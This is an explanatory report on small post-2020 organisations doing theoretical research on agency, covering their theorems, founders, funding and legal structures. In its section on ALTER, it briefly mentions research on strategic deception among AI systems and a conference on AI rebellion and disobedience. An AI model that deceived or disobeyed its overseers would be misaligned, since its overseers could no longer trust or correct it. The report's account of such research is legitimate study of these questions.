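# Small organisations founded after 2020 for theoretical research on agency

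## What are these groups, and what do they study?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are, how they reason and what makes their goals safe. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a hypothetical AI system. Researchers in the field run few experiments on AI models. Most of them are motivated by alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

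For most of the field's history, these researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, or alone on grants. After 2020, a few set up very small organisations. The main ones are the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) in Israel, its offshoot CORAL, Aligned AI in Oxford, Orthogonal, and Dovetail Research.

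### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

A typical question for these groups is whether a competent agent must contain a model of its surroundings. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which states that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. If so, someone worried about an agent could hope to find its model and read it. But the theorem has a poor reputation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics find the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" loose and doubt that the proof establishes its main claim.

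Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), four researchers at Google DeepMind, proved a more precise version in *General agents contain world models*. They describe the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the world then moves to a next state with some fixed probability. They define a world model as any close approximation to the full table of these probabilities. A goal is a chain of sub-goals ("reach the workshop, then pick up the tool") or a choice between several chains, and its depth *n* is the length of its longest chain. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. This definition does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

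The proof works by asking the agent questions. Imagine a robot on a slippery floor, whose "forward" command sometimes fails. Give it an either-or goal: try the command a hundred times from the same spot, and either have at most *k* attempts succeed or have more than *k* succeed, with its very first move showing which of the two it is going for. A competent robot goes for the likelier one. If *k* is 10 it will choose "more than"; if *k* is 95 it will choose "at most". Somewhere in between its choice flips, and the flipping point divided by a hundred is an estimate of how often the command works. Repeat this for every state, action and next state, and the whole table comes out, without anyone having looked inside the robot. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the error obeys

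$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the command works 70% of the time and the robot always reaches at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value at depth 101, and within about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough chains.

However, agents that are good only at immediate, one-step goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing useful about the probabilities from even an optimal agent of this kind, because its choices show only which action is more likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. An agent with a limited horizon, or one that falls short of the best possible success rate, can also do well without having learned about rare events.

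The agent "contains" the table in the sense that its policy, the complete rule from histories and goals to actions, determines the table. The theorem doesn't establish whether some part of the agent stores the table, as a phone stores a map. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes the weaker claim that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them much as a Bayesian would, but need not do so. In the earlier proofs, the agent receives its task as an explicit input, which the mathematician varies. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes that input. The agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the world has to be in its memory.

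Dovetail has worked on the same theorem. The DeepMind proof assumes an agent that never acts at random and that sees the whole state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent cannot avoid learning its environment by randomising its choices, provided that δ is below one half, although the estimate one can extract is worse. The paper also extends the result to partly hidden environments and shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough to recover the model.

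An experimenter with the same question would train a network and search its internal activity for something that corresponds to its surroundings. The finding would hold for that network, and perhaps for others like it. A theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, including systems that do not exist yet, so it appeals to people who worry about AI far more capable than today's. But real environments do not meet those conditions, because they are not small finite tables with fixed probabilities. Until somebody proves more, how much of the conclusion holds in them is a matter of judgement. Richens and colleagues combined the two kinds of work by also trying their method on trained agents, and they recovered accurate models even from some that badly violated the competence assumption.

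In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail describes its work as a bet that mathematical tools can efficiently identify the properties that separate safe AI systems from dangerous ones, such as how strong an optimiser a system is. It contrasts this approach with empirical exploration of existing models. It also concedes that its problems have no well-defined success criteria, because part of the task is to find definitions that other researchers will accept. The lack of clear criteria makes the field hard to fund and hard for outsiders to judge.

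### Where the work was done before

MIRI started in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013, according to its January strategy update (MIRI, 2024). From 2017 to 2020, MIRI gave priority to a set of more engineering-heavy projects. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that these projects had largely failed. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

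By 2023 MIRI's leadership thought it very unlikely that any alignment research would succeed in time, and prioritised policy and public communication, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed in a footnote to the January update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage. One reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so slow progress was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. That seems reasonable, though such a small sample is also weak evidence for optimism.

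In the January update, MIRI still promised to continue alignment research, and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it repeated that it would keep supporting technical programmes. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or using fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers a project's money for a fee, but decided against both.

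MIRI said that it and the team were "parting ways", but Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. By August he had been out of work for just over a month, had found no funding, and had opened a page where individuals could pay for his research directly. A reader commenting on MIRI's June newsletter on the forum LessWrong wondered why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research that the pause was meant to make time for.

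In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, so lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI said that it began cutting back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, well before the team left, and that it still supported some of this research.

Unlike these groups, the Future of Humanity Institute studied the theory of agents as one subject among many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. It employed Stuart Armstrong, who later co-founded Aligned AI and whose papers from those years include one on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April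 2024. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website that day.

Other researchers belonged to no institution, or only loosely to one. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* introduces Kosoy, a mathematician, as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many individual grants. An individual grant is paid to a named researcher, who holds and spends the money personally.

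So both institutions had stopped growing in this area by about 2020, more than three years before either let go of its last researchers working on it. ALTER, Aligned AI and Orthogonal were all founded in that period.

### The groups

| Group | Founder | Place | Year | Legal form | Research programme | Last known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTER | David Manheim | Israel | Begun 2021, launched 2022 | Israeli nonprofit (*amutah*) | Catastrophic risk and policy, with mathematical work on learning agents as one part | 2025: papers by Kosoy, its director of AI research |
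| CORAL | Vanessa Kosoy | Israel | After ALTER | Research group linked to ALTER | Learning-theoretic agenda | 2025: papers on learning and decision-making under uncertainty |
| Aligned AI | Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman | Oxford | 2022 | Benefit corporation | Concept extrapolation | 2025: paper on protecting language models from malicious prompts |
| Orthogonal | Tamsin Leake | Europe | 2023 | Announced as a nonprofit | QACI | 2024: writing by Leake |
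| Dovetail Research | Alex Altair | Remote | 2024 | Began as an individual grant | Theorems about the structure of agents | February 2026: Cifuentes's paper |

The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of learning agents that could be used to prove guarantees about alignment. Concept extrapolation is Aligned AI's term for extending a concept or value learned in one setting to new settings as its users would want. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is Orthogonal's proposal for a goal written entirely in mathematics. A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors may or must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

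The criteria for the table are that a group was founded after 2020, has only a handful of researchers, and has the theory of agency as a main line of its work. None of the five groups fits these criteria perfectly.

ALTER's subject matter fits this report least well, but it is included because it hosted Kosoy's agenda. Its launch announcement (ALTER, 2022) set out a plan to build an academic and policy community in Israel concerned with catastrophic risks. The announcement covered a conference, policy work and the hiring of one researcher for Kosoy's agenda. The EA Forum's entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* describes ALTER as a research and advocacy organisation.

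CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, fits the subject of this report exactly, but it is hard to say where the organisation begins. Kosoy leads research there, directs AI research at ALTER, and is studying for a doctorate at the Technion in Haifa. Kosoy describes the research in all three roles as the same. A fundraising site also lists a fiscally sponsored project in San Francisco for learning-theoretic researchers under two names, the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* and the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*. The second is easy to mistake for the Israeli association.

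People often call all these groups nonprofits, but Aligned AI is a company. It worked on trained models as well as theory. Orthogonal studied agent foundations from the start, but aimed more at one particular design for a safe goal than at a general account of agents. Dovetail's research fits the subject well, but it was less clearly an organisation, at least at first, because it grew out of a grant to Altair alone. Its size depends on whether one counts the people who pass through its fellowship.

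The table leaves out some newer, related groups. *Import AI 461* (Clark, June 2026) reported that researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute had joined with the alignment theory startup Timaeus to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Sequent has a portfolio of projects on the safety of superintelligent systems, a much broader aim than a theory of agents.

### How many people is this?

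Very few people do this research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates staffing for most of the research agendas it lists in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work by one person, or the equivalent in part-time work. The survey puts the learning-theoretic agenda at 3 FTEs. It gives a range of 1 to 10 for most of the neighbouring theoretical agendas, such as work on agents that modify themselves without losing their goals and work on how different minds come to share concepts. It gives no figure for agent foundations itself, but lists eight names, including Demski, Altair and Altair's colleague Alfred Harwood. It estimates more than 500 FTEs for the everyday methods that AI companies use to make their models behave.

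These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says its team are not specialists in almost any of the topics. A range of 1 to 10 allows for a tenfold error. The ranges cannot be added to get a total, because some people are listed under several headings. Demski, for example, is listed under both agent foundations and self-modifying agents. The Shallow Review's *Methodology* page adds that the survey used only public information, and that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance. A commenter who identified the work as their own also pointed out that another entry gave three papers titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work.

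The figure of 3 is probably more reliable than most, because the entry gives three names and Arb Research thanks Kosoy, among others, for comments. However, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request for CORAL, Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher and did not get it, which suggests the group had two members at the time. At this size, one hire or departure changes the whole agenda's staff by about a third.

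## Why found an organisation instead of living on individual grants?

A mathematician who studies agency needs an income and some colleagues, but no laboratory and rarely a large computing budget. Individual grants can cover these needs, and they supported Kosoy and others before the new groups existed. An organisation has to solve a problem that such grants don't, such as how to employ a second person or take money from donors who give only to charities.

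### Four ways to hold research money

The table compares the main options under American rules, since many of the field's funders are American. ALTER and Aligned AI are in other countries, where the details differ.

| | Individual grant | Fiscal sponsorship | Charity of one's own | Benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs contracts | The researcher | The sponsor | The charity | The company |
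| Who employs people | The researcher, as a self-employed person | The sponsor | The charity | The company |
| Who may give | Funders willing to pay individuals | Anyone who gives to charities | Anyone who gives to charities | Investors, customers and some grantmakers |
| Tax | Income tax on the researcher's pay | None on the grant, income tax on salaries | None on the grant, income tax on salaries | Tax on company profits, income tax on salaries |
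| Reporting | To the funder, often very little | To the sponsor, which files the returns | A yearly public return | Tax returns, and reports to shareholders |
| If the founder leaves | The work stops and the funder may want money back | The sponsor keeps the money for the same purpose | The board finds a successor or closes the charity | The founder may keep shares, and the company continues or closes |

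John Wentworth, who studies agency as an independent researcher, described life on individual grants in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He chose his own problems and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took about a day to write, and a decision usually came within a month.

Reporting on such grants is light. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, made public reports optional in 2021. A fund manager explained in the comments on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that some people had not applied because they did not want a public report, for instance out of fear for their job prospects.

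American researchers owe income tax on grant money that pays for their own work, as the Effing Foundation tells its grantees in *Do I have to pay taxes on grant funds I receive?* Government research fellowship stipends are also taxable, according to NIAID's *Is my National Research Service Award individual fellowship stipend considered taxable salary?*, although they do not count as salary. Brazil exempts research grants that count as donations if the funder gets no service or advantage in return, while Australia exempts only full-time students.

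A researcher who stops early may have to return part of a grant. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, set out terms in its *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* for grants that help people prepare for a career in the field. Someone who takes a full-time job partway through normally returns the share of the grant that covers the remaining time. Someone with a six-month grant of $30,000 who works half-time elsewhere for the last two months either continues for an extra month or returns $5,000. On the same terms, a researcher who left eight months into a one-year grant of $60,000 would owe $20,000.

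Under fiscal sponsorship, the project is not a separate legal entity. The sponsor, which is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, usually handles the project's accounts and legal compliance as well as its money (Northeastern University School of Law, *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships*, 2025). In the comprehensive version (Model A), the sponsor also employs the researchers.

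Ashgro, an American charity that sponsors AI safety projects, generally uses Model A. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, the project legally becomes Ashgro's and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro's clients have included Timaeus and AI Safety Info. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, AI Safety Info's coordinator credits Ashgro with working out how to pay a team scattered around the world.

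The main attraction is access to donors, since many private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants) give only to public charities. In return, the project has to follow the rules for charities, so it cannot campaign for a political candidate and can do only limited lobbying. These restrictions matter more to a group that also works on policy than to a mathematician.

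Sponsors also take a good deal of formal control. Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) gives the sponsor complete control over a Model A project and full legal liability for it. Superbloom also owns any intellectual property the project creates, unless otherwise agreed in writing.

When the founder of a sponsored project leaves, the money stays with the sponsor. If the project ends, the sponsor grants what remains to another organisation for the same purpose, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*. If the project moves to its own charity, the two sides sign an agreement to transfer its assets and debts. They also have to settle the staff's unused leave, as *Transfers in and out* notes. For the legal separation, the end date in a fixed-term employment contract is enough, according to Astera Institute's *Explore fiscal sponsorship*.

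Founders who set up their own charity can sign contracts and hire staff in its name, and its board can replace a founder who leaves. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-EZ* also require a US charity to show its application for exemption and its last three annual returns to anyone who asks, although it can normally withhold donors' names. Outsiders can therefore learn far more about a small charity's money than about an individual grant.

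Legal form affects how fast a funder can pay. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, checking an American charity involves little more than looking it up in the IRS database. Checks on a foreign nonprofit commonly take 45 to 90 days, and the grant sometimes carries formal reporting duties. An Israeli association such as ALTER would normally go through this slower procedure. Coefficient Giving can also fund organisations without charitable status, but the checks are stricter.

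A charity with one large donor has the extra problem of passing an IRS test of how much support it gets from the public, which it must do to count as a public charity in the long run. Coefficient Giving's grants count towards that test when they are paid through certain donor-advised funds, but not when they are paid through the Good Ventures Foundation.

Like a charity, a benefit corporation can hire, sign contracts and outlive its founder. It can also sell shares, which a charity cannot. It has no tax exemption, so it must work out and pay any tax due on a grant, and its donors get no deduction. The founders own part of it, and if one leaves, the others must settle who keeps which shares.

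### A grant of $60,000

Suppose a researcher wins $60,000 for a year's work. With an individual grant, the researcher receives the whole sum. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, so it would keep $3,000 to $6,000 and leave $54,000 to $57,000 for pay and expenses. The higher fee is about 11% of what remains, which is within the overheads of up to 15% of direct costs that Coefficient Giving typically allows. Some sponsors would reject the project as too small. Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of spending, but *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a minimum budget of $100,000 a year.

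The sponsor's tax exemption does not cover salaries, so the researcher pays income tax with or without a sponsor. Someone who already has the grant and works alone gets little for the sponsor's fee except less paperwork. Sponsorship is much more useful when the donor would otherwise refuse to pay, or when there is a second person to employ.

A separate charity looks cheaper. The IRS's *Form 1023 and 1023-EZ* lists fees of $600 for the full application and $275 for the short one. Only organisations with receipts of $50,000 a year or less can use the short form, according to The Tax Adviser's *Form 1023-EZ application fee will be lowered*, so an organisation that receives a $60,000 grant in one year must use the full one.

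A new charity that receives no more than $75,000 in its first tax year can send the IRS a brief electronic notice instead of an annual return. If it received $60,000 every year, it could do the same in its second year, but in its third its average would be over the $50,000 limit and it would have to file a return.

On fees alone, the charity saves $2,400 to $5,400 in its first year compared with Ashgro. But somebody has to run it, and a researcher who earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours costs $30 an hour. At that rate, the charity is cheaper than a 5% fee only if running it takes fewer than 80 hours in the first year, or fewer than 180 hours for a 10% fee. That time has to cover incorporation, a bank account, payroll, bookkeeping, board meetings and state filings. A few bills from a lawyer or accountant would cancel the saving.

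People disagree about how hard it is to get charitable status. A commenter on *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* estimated that it takes about four extra hours of work and several months of waiting. Another, who had read a book on the process but never tried it, expected it to be at least ten times as painful as opening a company. The first estimate is probably fair for the application, but it leaves out the payroll and accounts that follow. The wait is also awkward if the grant lasts only a year. A charity that applies within 27 months of its formation can generally have its tax exemption backdated, but that doesn't help if a funder wants to see the exemption before paying.

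For one researcher on $60,000, sponsorship is probably the better deal. It becomes a worse deal as a group grows, because the fee rises with revenue while many of a charity's filings stay the same. On a budget of $600,000, a fee of 5% to 10% is $30,000 to $60,000, enough to hire a part-time administrator. Ashgro itself recommends sponsorship for projects that are temporary or too small to manage a charity.

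### Do researchers need an organisation or just colleagues?

Marius Hobbhahn made the best-known case for new organisations in 2023, shortly after founding one, Apollo Research. He had once been more positive about working alone. In *Some advice on independent research*, he wrote that he had greatly enjoyed doing it for about a year alongside his doctorate, but warned that results varied a lot between people. By 2023 he thought independent research was a stopgap that suited only a few.

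His main reason was that living on individual grants is insecure. He argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, so the field was selecting for people without dependants. He had the impression that women were even less willing than men, but called this anecdotal. He also thought that most people get more done in a team and enjoy it more. Based on his own hiring round, he guessed that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them, depending on where one set the bar. Many of them would otherwise do no safety work, so he thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed.

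Hobbhahn admitted that as a founder he was biased, but his point about dependants is convincing. His claim about productivity is less well supported, at least for theory, because his examples came mostly from experimental work on AI models, where a team can divide up the engineering. Wentworth argued that research on agency suits independent people unusually well because nobody has yet found the right concepts. The field therefore needs researchers who are not tied to a senior colleague's or employer's plans. That argument is somewhat weaker when a founder, like Kosoy, already has a programme of defined problems that other mathematicians can work on.

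Wentworth was also writing when grant money was plentiful. In 2021 the field's main grantmaker complained that it had too few good projects to fund. By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, and even Demski struggled to find funding after leaving MIRI. A researcher in that position might well prefer a job to individual grants.

But a new organisation can offer its staff little more security than its own funding provides. The founder takes over the fundraising, and the others can concentrate on research until the money runs out. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, replied to Hobbhahn that the funder hoped to support more groups but that a new founder would not necessarily find it easy to raise money there.

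Much of what Hobbhahn wanted is available without a new legal entity. A sponsor can employ five people, run their payroll and give them an institutional address. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people try working together for half a year on independent funding, and disband if it went badly. Dovetail had a similarly modest start.

Other people think funders should back individuals and let them decide how to use the money. They argue that a funder who knows the field can judge a person more easily than it can judge an institution, that less of the grant goes on overheads, and that it is easier to see what the money achieved. They also suspect that a few people produce most of the value in any organisation. When this idea came up on LessWrong, a sceptic asked what it meant in practice, since individuals also have projects and collaborators. A supporter answered that researchers could join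 an institution and still hold their own grants, as many do at universities.

Hobbhahn had already considered the view that only a few exceptional people matter. He wrote that nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and that even they may achieve more with a team. The first point is a good reason to fund more people, but they could all work alone. Only the second favours organisations, and he offered little evidence for it.

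Wentworth's advice on winning grants suggests a better argument for organisations. As he understood the Long-Term Future Fund, an applicant needed a reference from someone its managers trusted, a record of good writing online, or an application that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem, which was rare. A strong mathematician from outside the field may have none of these. An organisation can hire one on its founder's judgement, and the funder has to trust only the founder. This matters for groups like CORAL, which need mathematical ability that grantmakers cannot easily assess.

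### The administrative load

Even a tiny company involves paperwork. Two founders incorporated Coordinal Research in 2025 to build software that would automate AI safety research. It was an engineering startup and an ordinary company rather than a benefit corporation, but a theory group would have had most of the same paperwork.

The founders hesitated between a nonprofit and a company until one of them lost patience and spent a day setting up a Delaware corporation through Stripe Atlas, an online service. A funder invested $125,000 in return for a right to future shares. The company then had to handle payroll, state and federal taxes, and intellectual property agreements, and manage outside firms that did its legal and office work.

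Closing down was slower. The founders parted on good terms in October 2025, but each owned half of the company, so separating their interests took time and care. A new partner started in November and left in late January, which meant settling intellectual property and pay again. The remaining founder, burned out and without funding, wound down the work in 2026. The company still exists but is dormant, and the funder's agreement is still in force.

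The founder later described the work as three jobs: building an organisation, doing research engineering and running cloud infrastructure. The founder thought independent funding with a loose affiliation might have been better, because it would have meant much less administration. A theory group has no cloud infrastructure to run, but in a group of two, one of the researchers still has to build the organisation.

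Fiscal sponsorship removes most of that work but takes away some of a project's freedom. The law treats a sponsor and all its Model A projects as one body, so a lawsuit or scandal in one project can hurt the rest, which gives the sponsor reason to be cautious. *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* gives the example of Effective Ventures, which housed several well-known charitable projects. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures' board stopped a pledge drive by one of these projects, Giving What We Can. The project's director explained that the board had adopted a conservative rule and had no time to consider exceptions.

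A group that publishes theorems is unlikely to raise legal concerns for its sponsor, but it could be affected by another project's problems. The essay still favours sponsorship for short projects and new groups, which describes most of the groups here in their first year.

The founder of Coordinal also complained that outside funding distorts the work. A nonprofit in AI safety has in effect one big funder to convince, which favours people with research credentials and familiar ideas. Companies drift towards security products because customers will pay for them. Independent researchers face similar pressure. Wentworth told them to write at length about their strategy, partly because that is how they get paid. But an employer has more reason than someone working alone to stay with a plan that funders already like, because it has to raise several salaries and a change of direction could put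 people out of work.

### Should it be a nonprofit?

Staff at Manifund, a nonprofit platform for charitable funding, argue that people who want to do good often make the mistake of choosing a nonprofit without considering a company. They think the choice should depend on who benefits from the work and whether any of those people can pay. A company that sells something finds out within days whether people want it, while a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months for its donors' next funding decision. A company can also raise money from investors and reinvest its revenue, so it can grow faster.

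By their calculation, a donor who pays the top US income tax rate of 37% can give $100 to a charity at the same personal cost as $63 to a company, so the charity gets about 59% more. The Manifund staff reply that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth far more. In expectation, such a chance makes an organisation 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as large, a gain of 90%. That is more than 59%, but by less than they suggest. A chance of about 6.5% would equal the tax advantage.

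A group that only proves theorems is unlikely to have even that chance, because anyone can use a published theorem for free, which leaves the group nothing to sell. The Manifund staff themselves recommend donations for work that has no possible customers. Investors might fund a theory group in the hope of a later product, but the group would then have to find one. Coordinal's founder, who took part in an accelerator for AI safety startups, reported that everyone there learned that strong funding meant giving up much of the safety vision. Becoming a benefit corporation offers limited protection because, as the Manifund staff concede, the law does little to make such a company put its public purpose first.

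Founding a company makes more sense when the research also leads to tools for existing AI systems. Aligned AI, for example, worked on trained models, which gave it at least a chance of finding paying customers.

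## How did ALTER come to house mathematical research on learning agents?

David Manheim, a policy researcher and visiting lecturer at the Technion in Haifa, began setting up ALTER in 2021. It was a spin-off of Effective Altruism Israel, the local branch of a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. ALTER became a registered nonprofit in March 2022, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*. Manheim announced the launch in June and hired Naham Shapiro as operations manager.

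ALTER covered a very wide range of subjects. It worked on AI policy and tried to interest Israeli academics in AI safety. In biosecurity, it encouraged Israel to take part in the Biological Weapons Convention, which the country has not joined, and studied how Israel could detect unknown pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. It also campaigned for compulsory iodine in table salt, because it estimated that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of the median child born in Israel by four points.

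A mathematical theory of learning agents was an odd addition to this list, and the practical reason for it was probably that the work needed an employer. Kosoy had a degree in mathematics and a long career in software, mostly in computer vision, before she began working on alignment in her free time. As she told Petillo, her posts on LessWrong led to invitations to workshops, then to pay from MIRI, and later to a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund that let her work full time. In April 2022 she advertised for a second mathematician to work on her agenda, and a funder was willing to pay for one. ALTER was in the same country as Kosoy and could be the employer. She also sat on its board, along with Manheim's former colleagues in Israeli effective altruism and outside researchers such as Shahar Avin, who joined in 2023.

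ALTER made its first hire, the mathematician Vadim Weinstein, in 2022 with a grant from the charitable arm of FTX, which collapsed that November. ALTER stopped using the money, and its bank barred it from receiving funds from international organisations, which held up its other grants. By mid-2023 ALTER admitted that the appointment had been "not as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to give the next researcher more guidance, and to hire people only once she understood what they intended to work on. ALTER also thought it needed a research manager but had no money for one.

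Ram Rachum, ALTER's first AI safety fellow, was more productive. ALTER met him through a conference it held at the Technion in 2022. He studied cooperation and strategic deception among AI systems, partly with researchers at DeepMind, and co-organised a conference in London on rebellion and disobedience in AI. He completed the fellowship in 2023, shortly after AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, accepted one of his papers. He then looked for funding to continue as an affiliate. Kosoy is also interested in how agents interact, but Rachum approached the subject through machine learning.

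The war that began in October 2023 took up almost all of the Israeli government's attention. In its end-of-year update, ALTER reported that its work on infectious disease, the Biological Weapons Convention and salt had nearly stopped. Weekly co-working days for people interested in AI safety were also on hold. The salt campaign later recovered, and by the end of 2025 the Ministry of Health had committed to a regulation, according to ALTER (2025). The war affected the mathematical research less because much of it was already moving to the United States.

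### From ALTER to CORAL

In 2023 a new American project, fiscally sponsored by Ashgro, started hiring people to work on Kosoy's agenda outside Israel. It was independent of ALTER, although ALTER supported it and for a time called it ALTER-US. That year it hired Gergely Szucs, who applied the theory to the interpretation of quantum physics. ALTER (2024) reported that by mid-2024 the project had also hired Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor and had been developing the theory with Kosoy for years.

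In 2024 Kosoy joined ALTER as a researcher on Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's contract is with Ashgro, and ALTER is a subcontractor. Kosoy leads the research and manages the American team. Leaders of projects that Ashgro sponsors usually work for Ashgro, but Kosoy works for ALTER, an Israeli association.

By mid-2025, ALTER (2025) described Kosoy's team as a separate organisation, and Szucs had left to pursue interests outside mathematics and alignment. The team is now called CORAL. A donation page lists the *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project* as a fiscally sponsored project in Wilmington, Delaware, with the same one-sentence description as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, so CORAL is almost certainly the American project under a new name. It is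 separate from ALTER, but it seems to be legally part of its fiscal sponsor rather than an independent charity.

Both groups were active in 2026. CORAL's latest paper, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), came out in October. It lists CORAL as Vinayak Pathak's only affiliation, so the group has evidently found another researcher since Kosoy's unsuccessful funding request. According to ALTER (2026), CORAL has money until about the end of 2027, including for Kosoy's salary, which still goes through ALTER. ALTER still helps with administration too.

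ALTER itself now works mainly on AI policy, and expects its funding to last until the end of 2028. Manheim helps write international standards, including one on human oversight of AI systems that is nearly finished. The evidence that this work has influence is thin. ALTER cites an estimate by language models of a 40% probability that a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, drew on its paper about audit standards, but such an estimate is very weak evidence.

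### What Kosoy is trying to build

Kosoy describes an agent informally as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to turn this description into an exact definition and prove what follows from it. The work starts with the existing mathematics of learning and involves finding what a theory of agents still lacks.

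She argues for theory on the grounds that people will need AI systems powerful enough to defend them against dangerous ones. Harmlessness alone is not enough, since a program that does nothing is harmless. Such powerful systems would have to plan in situations very unlike their training data, and she thinks it is extremely unclear whether existing algorithms would remain aligned there. A theorem could in principle cover those situations. She does not focus on neural networks, because nobody has a good mathematical account of why they work, but she hopes to fit them into the theory once somebody does. She also wants the theory to cover humans, so that it can describe how an AI system might learn their values.

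This research takes time. When Petillo interviewed Kosoy, after MIRI had turned to policy, she expected AI that threatens human survival to be several decades away. Like the LessWrong reader who questioned MIRI's decision, she thought a pause in AI development would give researchers time to do this work. People who expect dangerous AI much sooner can still think the theory is worth pursuing, but only if they expect governments to delay AI long enough.

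Kosoy lists several areas of current work in her funding request for CORAL. One is a theory of agents that reason about their own reasoning, which could also explain how an agent avoids irreversible mistakes. Another is compositional learning theory, which would explain how learners benefit from complicated things being made of simpler, reusable parts. She also works on situations with several agents, which ordinary learning theory has difficulty handling.

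### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Learning theorists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the best policy would have. The simplest setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, the learner picks one of several machines and sees its payout. If the best machine pays 0.7 a round on average, and the learner earns 6,900 in 10,000 rounds, its regret is 7,000 − 6,900 = 100.

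A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*. If it grows like √*T*, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, ignoring constants, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the average stays the same however long the learner runs.

Most guarantees of low regret assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment, a condition known as realizability. Without it, even a Bayesian who calculates perfectly can fail. For example, a Bayesian might start out thinking that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, when it is really 0.6. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian favours 0.8 by more than 6,000 to one. If then offered a choice each round between a sure 0.7 and a bet that pays 1 on heads, the Bayesian always takes the bet, expecting an average of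 0.8 but getting 0.6. This loses an average of 0.1 a round compared with the sure payment, and more tosses only make the Bayesian more confident in 0.8.

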